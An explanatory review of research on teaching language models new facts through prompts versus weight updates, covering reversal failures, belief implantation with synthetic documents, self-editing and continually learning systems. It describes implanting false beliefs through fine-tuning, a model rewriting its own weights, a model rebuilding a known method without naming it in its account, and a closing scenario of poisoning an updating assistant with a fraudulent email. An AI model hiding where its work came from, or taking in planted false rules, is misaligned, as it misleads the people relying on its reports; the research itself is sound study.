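*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of fine-tuning language models that would beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from January 2026 in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch chose SDPO because the paper was too new for either model to have seen.

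On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but its method was slow. The figure was 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and left out gains from rerunning nearly identical experiments. Even this seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

While Epoch was preparing the results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it in its account of the work. Claude Fable 5.1 also began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly, and neither model matched the original.

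Astra's result suggests that newer training data can help a great deal on a task of this kind. Astra could draw on the method in an empty session without being told it was relevant. But Astra is also a stronger model than Sol in general, and would probably have done better even without having seen the paper. Fable 5.1 had also been trained on the method and made little use of it. The test covers only one method, SDPO, and its inventors had to devise it without reading about it, so the older models' failure reflects the difficulty of invention as well as the age of their data.

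Stated cutoffs would not have shown which models had been trained on the paper. Sol's is 16 February 2026, after the paper came out, and its answers to the financial questions suggest that its training data included some events from well into the spring. Owen and Bye had better evidence for the newer models, which showed signs of having memorised the paper's details.

Epoch also ran the task after giving Fable 5 the full text of the paper, which makes the cleanest comparison because it changes the context but not the weights. Fable 5 still fell short of SDPO's published results, so the obstacle was not only missing information but also the difficulty of carrying out the method.

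With internet access, Sol might have found the paper, but it would have had to search for recent work on fine-tuning in general and recognise which of many new methods was worth trying. Astra searched the files it had been given for "SDPO", which it could do only because it already knew the name.

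## The same facts in the prompt and in the weights, compared

Epoch gave one model a research paper in its prompt and tested others that had probably trained on it, but those models also differed in general ability. Invented facts allow a fairer comparison because researchers can put the same fact in a model's prompt or train it into its weights. If both methods worked equally well, a developer could avoid much of the retraining lag by training each change into the weights as it happened.

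### Training on one sentence

In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, O'Neill (2026) tested 247 invented facts, most of which contradict what a model would normally predict, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C."

Fine-tuning lowers the surprise at each token of this sentence. After "melts when", the network might at first give "cooled" a probability of 1%, since metals normally melt when heated, for a surprise of −log(0.01), or 4.6. After enough repetitions, the probability might be 90% and the surprise 0.1. O'Neill mostly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

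The model can now recite the fact. If someone asks for Zorvathine's unusual property, the model has to produce roughly the words it was trained on, in the same order.

Reversing the fact is harder. "Which metal melts when cooled below −10 °C?" asks for the name, but the name came first in the training sentence, so the network never had to predict it from the property. A Bayesian who learned the fact would also learn its reverse. Suppose there are 100 equally likely metals, each with a 0.1% chance of fitting this description. If Zorvathine's chance rises to 90%, the probability that a metal fitting the description is Zorvathine rises from 1% to 0.9/(0.9 + 99 × 0.001), or about 90%. A network's predictions in the two directions need not agree like this. But when the sentence is in the prompt, attention can match the question's words to the property and retrieve the name beside it.

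A two-step inference needs a fact that the sentence doesn't mention. To work out whether a solid Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen, for example, the model has to recall the property, know that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C, and conclude that the container would melt.

### Facts that work in one direction

The failure to reverse facts is named after *The Reversal Curse*, in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about fictional celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time. Given the name, it produced the description 0.1% of the time. Models trained with the name first, when given the description, assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one.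 The paraphrases didn't help, because they all kept the original order. When the fact was in the prompt, the models could reverse it.

Later work suggests that reversal failures come from word order, not from a failure to understand inverse relations. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models that had seen facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a one-billion-weight model's score on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing the mix of training data. But *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a true statement. For example, a model that has learned that all eagles are birds would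 be wrong to conclude that all birds are eagles.

A model that answers in both directions may still lack a single representation of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) describes networks trained to fill in hidden parts of each training sentence. On the celebrity facts, this raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 45% for a version of Google's Gemma 3, and to 86% for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Accuracy fell back to zero if the name was never hidden, so the networks had learned the reverse direction only because they were trained to fill in the name.

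They then compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish the change between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. The model seems to store the two directions separately, though the probe would have missed a more complicated link between them. In a firm, the answers to "Who approves large claims?" and "What does the finance desk approve?" depend on the same arrangement. If a network stores them separately, an update could correct one answer and leave the other unchanged.

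### Combining two new facts

A model can fail to combine facts even when it knows each one perfectly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs, the training data also included the answer to where the first person's spouse was born, to teach the models to combine facts. On 243 new pairs, the models could answer this question if they reasoned in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

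Llama could often answer immediately when both facts were in the prompt or had appeared in the same training document. It also got about 20% of questions right when one fact was new and the other came from pre-training, as when a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala and the question asks who created it. The liquid nitrogen question is of this kind, because only the fact about Zorvathine is new.

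Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on the marriage lets the model give "Hay" as an answer, but not use it to look up another fact. They also considered a simpler explanation, that the model stores the second fact in a layer the computation has already passed. They tested this by training the first fact into early layers and the second into later ones, but it didn't help.

### A comparison on the same data

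These experiments each test one kind of failure. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two ways of learning more broadly. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt contained only a random eighth of the documents, because the model did worse with longer prompts. The model answered by giving a probability to each of several options.

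| Material | What the model had to infer |
|---|---|
| 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities | The name from the description |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp |
| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | How troff and yomp are related |
| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words | Reversals, chains of inference, and facts about a category known only by its parent |

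On the questions about celebrities, the model was almost always right with the documents in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names would have scored 25%, so the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. It tended to choose names that had followed a description in training, regardless of the question. The failure therefore came partly from competition with other facts, not just from a missing link between description and name.

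The gap was smaller elsewhere. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right in the articles about animals, where other facts could support the same conclusion. For example, the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings both suggest that eagles are birds. The prompt was hardly better than fine-tuning for the categories known only by their parent. Accuracy with the prompt also depended on familiar material, and dropped greatly when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names. With a smaller version of Gemini, plain fine-tuning beat the prompt on some tests, including chains of inference.

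Lampinen and colleagues also invented a procedure for transforming formulas, loosely based on differentiation. With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples to the prompt hardly changed the result, whereas fine-tuning improved steadily. This gives some support to the view that fine-tuning suits skills better than facts, although they describe the experiment as preliminary.

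To fix this, they had a model draw the inferences before training. They asked it to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to work out what each document implied when combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original documents and these inferences worked as well as putting the documents in the prompt on celebrity reversals, and often better on the animal articles. The expense memo could likewise be expanded into sentences stating that large claims go to finance, that finance approves large claims, and that the head of department's absence no longer delays them.

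The difficulty is guessing which inferences people will need. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from research on rats. A rat that explores a maze when it isn't hungry still learns where the food is, and goes straight there later when it needs it. Networks lack this ability and mostly learn what the current task calls for. The study found that they could use an old experience much more flexibly if it was retrieved into the context window. But the experiments ensured that the right record was always among those retrieved, which real memory systems often fail to do.

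### What varied examples add

O'Neill tested how much of this flexibility a fact gains from better training data. He trained Qwen3-4B on each fact either by repeating the bare statement with trivial changes or by using 24 varied items, including paraphrases, questions with answers, worked implications and contrasts with what the model would normally assume. He then asked five types of question written by a different model family. Without the fact, the original model answered only 1–7% of them correctly.

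| Question type | Example | Bare statement | Varied examples | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is Zorvathine's unusual property? | 97% | 88% | 99% |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it when it gets colder than −10 °C? | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Application | How would you liquefy a solid sample? | 52% | 73% | 91% |
| Composition | Could it hold liquid nitrogen? | 40% | 60% | 83% |
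| Counterfactual | Does cooling make it melt or freeze? | 23% | 45–50% | 75% |

Training on the bare statement made the model slightly better at reciting the fact but much worse at using it. O'Neill tried more repetition, increasing training from 24 steps to 192, but accuracy on the last type of question stayed at 21–23%.

He also graded every answer twice. For the lenient grade, stating a fact from which the right conclusion follows was enough, while the strict grade required the conclusion itself. If a model responds to the liquid nitrogen question only by stating that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes the lenient grade and fails the strict one. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model recites a fact without using it. In a controlled experiment with 32 facts, the difference was 27.4 points after training on the bare statement and 5.4 after training on 24 different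 restatements, none of which contained a conclusion. Training on examples with worked conclusions gave scores 8.7 points lower than training on the restatements.

So a model can use a fact more easily after training on many versions of it, even if none of them spells out the consequences. Paraphrases didn't help with reversals in Berglund and colleagues' experiments, but that need not conflict with this result, because O'Neill's questions nearly always name the substance, which lets the model start from the same cue as in training. Varied training text evidently helps a model do more with a fact it can already retrieve from the question, but doesn't help it retrieve the fact from a cue that training never used.

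Context distillation was the best method O'Neill tried for questions that combine a fact with outside knowledge. A copy of the original model answers with the fact in its prompt, and the model in training learns to match that copy's probabilities without the fact in its own prompt. Its accuracy was 70%, 13 points lower than with the fact in the prompt. On questions that needed two newly written facts, the models got 32% right from their weights and 91% with both facts in the prompt, although O'Neill tested only 14 pairs.

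### What later facts do to earlier ones

Catastrophic forgetting, the damage that new training does to old knowledge, happens because different facts depend on the same weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights and its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Fact A requires an output of 10 for the input (1, 1), and gradient descent from zero reaches w₁ = w₂ = 5. Fact B requires an output of 0 for (1, 0). Training on B alone lowers w₁ from 5 to 0, which also lowers the output for A from 10 to 5. The network could have stored both facts with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10, and training on both together would have found those values. But the loss during training on B did not include the error on A.

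O'Neill wrote 20 facts into the model one after another, then tested it on the earlier ones. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when O'Neill used bare statements and 46% with varied examples. In a longer run with varied examples, accuracy levelled off at 25–28% after 100 facts.

A further experiment found that varied examples do not store a fact more securely. O'Neill stored 24 facts by one method and, after each, stored ten more by either the same method or the other. The figures below cover only questions that the model could answer just after the fact was stored.

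| | Later facts written as bare statements | Later facts written with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier fact stored as a bare statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Earlier fact stored with varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The result depended on how the later facts were written, and the method used for the earlier fact made no detectable difference. Repeating one sentence also changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, so the size of the change may explain part of the result. The damage extended beyond the stored facts. After training on ten bare statements, the model scored 45.5 points lower on questions with the fact in the prompt than it did after training on ten facts with varied examples. A fact is safer in the context than in the weights, but the network must still be able to use it.

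It is less clear what happened to the forgotten facts. O'Neill argues that the model still stored them but had lost access to them. After training on bare statements, about 70% of the wrong answers about forgotten facts contained the most recently written fact. For example, a question about Zorvathine might be answered with the fact about the newest substance. The forgotten statements also kept 57–67% of the increase in log probability that training had given them.

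That percentage makes the forgetting look smaller than it is, because log probabilities compress large differences. Suppose a statement's log probability rises from −30 to −2 when the model learns it, then falls to −12. The model has kept 18 of the 28 points it gained, or 64%, but the statement is now about 22,000 times less likely than it was just after training. O'Neill also found that the model answered 77–80% of the questions about forgotten facts once their statements were back in the prompt. The model could therefore still use such facts, but this doesn't show that any trace in the weights helped, since the original model can do the same with a fact it has never seen. The remaining log probability does show that some trace survived, but nobody has yet shown that a model could recover the answer from it.

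Some of the damage is avoidable. The loss of general abilities correlated closely with how far the model's predictions had moved from the original's, and using a frozen copy of the original as the teacher in context distillation kept that distance small. Retaining earlier facts was harder. O'Neill tried removing the part of each update that he predicted would make the model forget them, but this improved retention by only 1.4 points, no better than removing a random part. All these results come from small Qwen models and single-sentence facts, so results might be better with larger models or richer material.

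### When a written fact becomes part of the world model

The strongest evidence that a weight update can change a model's wider picture of the world comes from training on far more text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all assumed one false fact. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages. One of their 24 facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The model then used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, discussed safety in commercial bakeries and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget.

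A persuasive prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on tasks like these. But when another model argued against the fact over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the fine-tuned model usually defended it. Training worked less well on facts that clash with basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use that law to solve physics problems, but identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

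Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar difference in Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. Models with the fact in their weights presented it as their own knowledge and held to it more firmly when a user pushed back. But after fine-tuning on documents about 10,000 other facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, a model treated new prompted facts as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. It still gave in to pushback more easily than models with the fact in their weights.

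A weight update can therefore add to a world model in the sense used by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, at least judging by behaviour, because it changes answers to many questions that were not in the training material. Even training on a repeated sentence does more than store words, since it raised accuracy on questions like the liquid nitrogen one from almost nothing to 40%. How much an update adds depends on whether the training material presents the fact in many forms and from the directions in which people will ask about it, whether the fact fits with what the model already knows, and what the developer writes into the weights afterwards. Working out how a reorganised office runs would require combining several new facts, and no experiment here shows a model doing that reliably from its weights without reasoning in writing.

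For the expense procedure, resistance to challenge could even be a disadvantage. An assistant that answers "according to Tuesday's memo" lets the employee check whether the memo is still in force. One that has learned the rule from thousands of documents might keep repeating it when challenged, after the firm has changed the procedure again.

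## Systems that change their weights while in use

In the experiments with invented facts, researchers chose what the model should learn, wrote the training text and ran the fine-tuning. A system that learns during use has to do some or all of this itself. Its designers must decide what starts an update, which weights it changes, what signal guides it, and whether the change remains after the session ends. Researchers have tried four main designs.

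| Design | What starts an update | What changes | Signal | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Another 1,000 or so tokens of text | Some weights in the last quarter of the network | Surprise at the text just read | Lost |
| Self-written training data | A new passage or puzzle | A small set of added weights | Surprise at text the model wrote about it | Kept |
| Sleep | A set number of steps | Newly activated weights in slow-changing layers | Difference from the model's predictions before sleep | Kept |
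| Self-rewriting | A session that people set up | Almost any weights the model picks | Graded answers to practice problems | Kept if the model submits the edit |

### Training on the text being read

An ordinary transformer compares each new token with all earlier ones, so tokens cost more to process as the text gets longer. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let attention reach back only about 8,000 tokens. Their model stores what it read before that by training on it. After each batch of b tokens, some of its weights W change to

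Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − (η/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here ℓₜ is the surprise at token t, ∇ℓₜ is its gradient (the direction in which changing the weights raises the surprise fastest), and η sets the step size. The sum covers the tokens in the batch. With batches of about 1,000 tokens, the weights change 128 times while the model reads 128,000 tokens.

Sutton objected that nothing changes in a language model when its prediction turns out wrong. In this design the weights do change, although the predictions are still about text. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter from New York University's Center for Data Science, describes a counterpart in robotics, a world model that adapts while it plans if, for example, an object weighs less than expected.

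The starting weights W₀ matter a great deal. Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they stand, so it minimises the average of ℓₜ(W₀). Tandon and colleagues looked for weights that predict well while they keep changing. With one update per token, this means minimising

L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens. The training software has to calculate how a small change in W₀ would alter every later update, so it takes gradients of gradients. In a small experiment on networks without attention layers, updating from ordinary starting weights hardly helped, while updating from these specially trained ones predicted text almost as well as full attention. The extra calculation is expensive. According to NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, it makes this phase 3.4 times slower than standard pre-training on texts of 8,000 tokens.

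The largest model had three billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens. On books of 128,000 tokens, it predicted the next token slightly better than a model of the same size with full attention, and ran 2.7 times faster. NVIDIA reports a 35-fold speed-up at two million tokens.

A model could predict text better and still fail to recall a particular detail. Tandon and colleagues tested recall by hiding a pass key in texts of different lengths and asking the models to repeat it.

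| Length of text (tokens) | Share within reach of limited attention | Full attention | Limited attention | Limited attention with weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

The updating model's scores almost equal the share of the text that its attention could still reach. It apparently found the key when the key was recent and otherwise had no usable trace of it. A random key is the hardest thing to store this way, because the text mentions it only once and nothing else in the text depends on it. A procedure that shapes hundreds of emails might be retained better, but a single memo about the finance desk could be lost like the key. NVIDIA compares retrieval to a notepad that supplements a brain, and recommends keeping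 it for such details.

Each new text starts again from W₀, so these updates are a form of short-term memory stored in the weights. They blur the distinction between reading and training. Dherin and colleagues showed that some change of weights could always imitate the effect of context. These systems make such a change and discard it before the next text.

### Models that write their own training text

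Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning works much better if a model first spells out what a document implies. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this well. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of implications. Software then uses LoRA to fine-tune the model on the passage and the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions without seeing the passage.

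To improve the writing, the team sampled five self-edits for each passage, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each, and tested the copies. They then trained the model to write self-edits more like the one whose copy scored best. Two rounds with 50 passages each were enough. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about the passages after training on either one passage or 200 together.

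| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained writer's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone made almost no difference to accuracy. With 200 passages, most of the gain came from also training on implications the model wrote, and teaching it to write better ones added only 2.8 points. Even the best version missed more than half of the questions, although Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could understand when they were in its context window.

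The team also tested SEAL on ARC puzzles, using a model with one billion weights. The model chose how to create more training examples from the few it was given, for instance by rotating or reflecting them, and picked settings such as the learning rate. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had practised making them and 0% without any weight update. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the team had selected puzzles known to be solvable with good settings.

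SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When the model took in one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually fell. Learning to write self-edits is also slow, because every candidate needs its own fine-tuning run and test, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The 500 candidates in the two rounds would take four to six hours if run one after another. This stage also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which documents such as office memos don't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too.

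### Copying recent changes into slower layers

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed at Google to deal with forgetting. Blocks of the network update at different rates, so one might change every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, so the system tries to pass its contents to the slower block first.

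Whenever the fast block is due for an update, the model stops taking input and goes through a "sleep":

1. The software calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It activates a small set of unused weights in the slower block.
3. It trains only these weights, until the model with the updated fast block predicts much the same things as the model did before the update. The model generates the text for this training itself.
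4. It applies the update and clears any small sets of weights that the fast block had accumulated, which makes room for new material.

If the fast block learned this week's approval procedure, the slower block should hold it by the time next week's emails arrive. The older weights in the slower block stay frozen, which protects what they already store. In practice, the spare weights exist from the start and the software switches them on as needed, so their number is limited.

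Sleep has a later stage called dreaming, which builds on SEAL. The model writes training text about recent material, with randomly chosen parts of the network also activated to encourage unusual combinations. The software keeps the most promising texts, plus a few random ones for variety, and rewards the model for those that improve a copy fine-tuned on them.

On SEAL's question-answering test, the best version of the sleep system scored 48.9% with one passage and 46.2% with 200. Behrouz and colleagues measured 46.7% and 43.2% for SEAL itself, close to the original figures. Without dreaming, the sleep system's score fell to about 36% in both cases, so most of its success on this test came from dreaming, the idea it shares with SEAL. On the ARC puzzles, the sleep system scored 80%, which is three more successes than SEAL if it had the same 40 attempts.

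The stronger evidence concerns forgetting. In the test with Manchu and Kalamang, models with more sleep stages translated better after learning both languages, and a model with three stages did almost as well as when it learned each language alone. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost at least one of the two. But the test covered only two languages, while a model used as an office assistant would have to keep learning new material for years. The study also used only models with at most about eight billion weights.

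*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) uses "sleep" in a different sense, to mean passing a chunk of context through the network several times to refine how the model represents it. With four passes, models of up to 1.2 billion weights needed 2.39 times fewer tokens of unfamiliar code to predict it as well as a model without the extra passes. The extra passes make better use of the context window but cause no lasting change to the model.

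### A model that edits its own numbers

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model edit its own weights without gradient descent. In November, they gave Qwen3.5-27B its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and access to its weights through Python. The model could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, to inspect its activations or compare an edited copy with the original. It then submitted an edit or left its weights unchanged.

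Its main weakness was that it didn't know when to stop. In one session with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of its answers ran out of space, but 96% of those it finished were right. The model compared its activations for finished and unfinished answers, found the direction u that separated them at layer 8, and changed two weight matrices there by the rule

W → W − 0.05·uuᵀW

The edit slightly reduces the layer's output in the direction of u. For example, if u were (1, 0), it would shrink the first row of W by 5% and leave the second row unchanged. The edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

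In a later version of the experiment, software also tested each edit on problems that the model couldn't see or use, before the model chose whether to submit it. Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, so fewer answers ran out of space.

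This is a real improvement, but the model corrected a habit and did not learn anything about the world. It used the practice problems to find where it was failing, and the edits don't store the problems' content. The gains also did not accumulate, because every session began from the original weights. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions, but three unrelated edits would come in rising order of accuracy one time in six by chance.

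The researchers also tested whether the model could find a fault. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero, and told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the matrix by looking for unusually large weights and capped them, along with large weights in 19 healthy matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%, and would have reached 55.0% if the model had left the healthy matrices alone. The repair also raised accuracy across six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested it only on text. This shows that a model can investigate a network's weights sensibly, but the noise was 200 times larger than normal weights, which made it much easier to find than an outdated belief would be, such as one about who approves expenses.

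Smaller models in the same family failed. The two-billion-weight model made no edit, and the four-billion-weight model repeatedly broke itself, then withdrew its changes. The nine-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. However, they describe one session per task for each smaller model and several for the largest, whose first session also produced no usable edit.

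### Eight methods on four kinds of change

Each of these studies tested its own method on tasks that suited that method. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, without written reasoning. They took the model through a series of stages and, after each one, tested it on every stage, past and future.

| Method | What it changes | How it learns |
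|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The system prompt | Rewrites the prompt and keeps versions that score well |
| ACE | A written playbook | Adds, keeps or drops pieces of advice |
| SFT | All weights | Fine-tunes on correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Fine-tunes while staying close to its own earlier predictions |
| GRPO | All weights | Tries eight answers and reinforces those that beat the average |
| SDPO | All weights | Tries eight answers and learns to prefer the better ones |
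| Cartridges | A block of stored activations | Compresses the material into the block |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, reset after each input | Trains on the input |

SDFT and SDPO use distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another model or an earlier version of itself. GRPO and SDPO are online reinforcement learning methods, since the model learns from answers it has just produced.

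The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern, slightly less severely. SDFT was the only method that finished all three subjects at or above the original model's level, though SDPO also kept its gains in finance and biology. The two compression methods hardly learned the new subjects.

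Some of this forgetting may be superficial. Each subject required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. If GEPA rewrote the prompt for biology and dropped the instruction for formatting finance answers, the finance score would fall sharply even though the model could still do the calculations. A developer could also save the finance prompt and reload it for finance questions. Fine-tuned weights are harder to separate by subject, unless each subject has its own set.

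**Changed facts.** This test used facts that changed between four copies of Wikipedia, dated from November 2025 to February 2026. It also used facts that stayed the same, which an update should leave alone. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.18 in the first period and 0.24 in the third (where 1 is perfect), but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on stable facts. GRPO improved on the original model's changed-fact score by an average of 1.6 points, and by 6.2 in the second period, without the same loss on stable facts.

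The researchers then found that many of the "changes" were only new formatting or reordered lists. For a question about São Paulo's twin city, the only accepted answer was "Buenos Aires", although a city can have many twins. They built a cleaner version with unambiguous facts and partial credit. With SFT and SDFT, the model neither learned the changed facts nor got worse on the stable ones. With GRPO and SDPO, it scored about 0.22 on changed facts in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the original model, and got little or no worse on stable facts.

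This weakens the study's conclusion that distillation on new facts corrupts old ones. Online reinforcement learning still replaces facts best, but by a small margin. If the cleaner test also had about 50 questions per period, as the first version did, a rise of 0.05 means only two or three more correct answers. The test also may not have given fine-tuning a fair chance. Each method that trained all the weights made about 16 updates per stage, covering each of 500 facts once, whereas O'Neill used at least 24 steps to teach a model one fact. The study also lists separate sets of facts for training and testing. If these don't overlap, even perfect memory of the training facts would hardly raise the score. GEPA had an advantage here because it selected prompts by their scores on a validation set that contained changed facts.

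No method came close to what a search would achieve, since O'Neill's model recalled almost every fact that was in its prompt.

In a test of learning from weak signals, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on about 500 reports per year from 2015 to 2020. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, and GEPA and ACE also did badly on future years. SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62% on future years but stayed near 50% on past years.

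GRPO fails when outcomes are mostly luck because it reinforces lucky guesses as strongly as well-founded predictions. Suppose four of its eight answers are "up" and four are "down", and the share price rises. Each "up" gets a score of +1 relative to the group and each "down" gets −1, even if nothing in the report pointed to a rise. SDFT's predictions change less because the method also keeps them close to its earlier ones.

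Its 62% is weaker evidence than it looks. Near the end of the series, only 2020 was still in the future, and each year had 50 test reports, so 62% means 31 correct out of 50. Guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

In the last test, agents carried out chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook raised Qwen-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-8B failed every chain of three or more steps. Afterward, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. But it was fine-tuned on successful runs by larger models, so this is stronger evidence that it can learn from their examples than from its own experience.

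The pattern still makes sense, even where the margins are small. A method that updates quickly can replace an old fact but also fits noise, while a method tied to its earlier predictions resists both changes. An assistant encounters both new facts and noise. It should accept Tuesday's memo at once, but shouldn't conclude from two late refunds in one week that the finance desk is slow. Harrington and colleagues caution that the methods' ranking might differ for larger models or models that reason in writing.

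### Whether released models learn from use

No leading laboratory is publicly known to update a released model's weights from its users' sessions as they happen. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 post by two of the researchers behind the sleep system, describes deployed language models as "largely static", with a fixed knowledge cutoff. The nearest commercial practice is the batch updating that Javed described at Cursor. A company could do something similar without announcing it, so the lack of public evidence isn't conclusive. But the systems in these studies have between one billion and 27 billion weights, and none has run for months with real customers.

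### The costs of updating a model in use

Forgetting is the best-known technical obstacle. Tandon and colleagues pair each small network that updates with a second one that stays fixed, so that the second can hold knowledge from pre-training. The sleep system freezes old weights and trains new ones. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising self-edits that harm earlier answers, or restricting updates to directions that don't affect those answers. O'Neill tried something close to this restriction, and it hardly helped. Sutton, however, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, according to Sequoia Capital's summary of his interview. This algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network. It is best known for keeping a network able to learn new things, which is a different problem from preventing forgetting.

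Developers also have to decide whether customers share one set of weights or each get their own. If they share, what the model learns at a firm where the finance desk approves large claims will interfere with what it learns at a firm where the head of department does. Separate sets avoid this but cost more to store and run. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a 27-billion-weight model takes up 54 gigabytes, so a thousand firms would need 54 terabytes. Running separate copies costs more because companies save money by processing many customers' requests together through the same weights. Small additions such as LoRA reduce both costs. An edit like the one Fan and colleagues' model made is smaller still, since a few lines of code can describe it.

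Learning from use also lets other people influence what a model learns. Harrington and colleagues warn that someone could inject false data to steer a model that updates quickly. For example, a fraudster might email the firm to say that claims below £5,000 no longer need receipts. If the email is only in the context window, its effect ends with the session. If the assistant has copied it into a note, someone can delete the note. Once the false rule is in the weights, there is no line of text to delete, and the assistant may defend the rule, as Slocum and colleagues' model did with the false baking temperature. Checking sources before training on them would help, but the assistant would need to judge which emails to trust before it had learned how the firm works.

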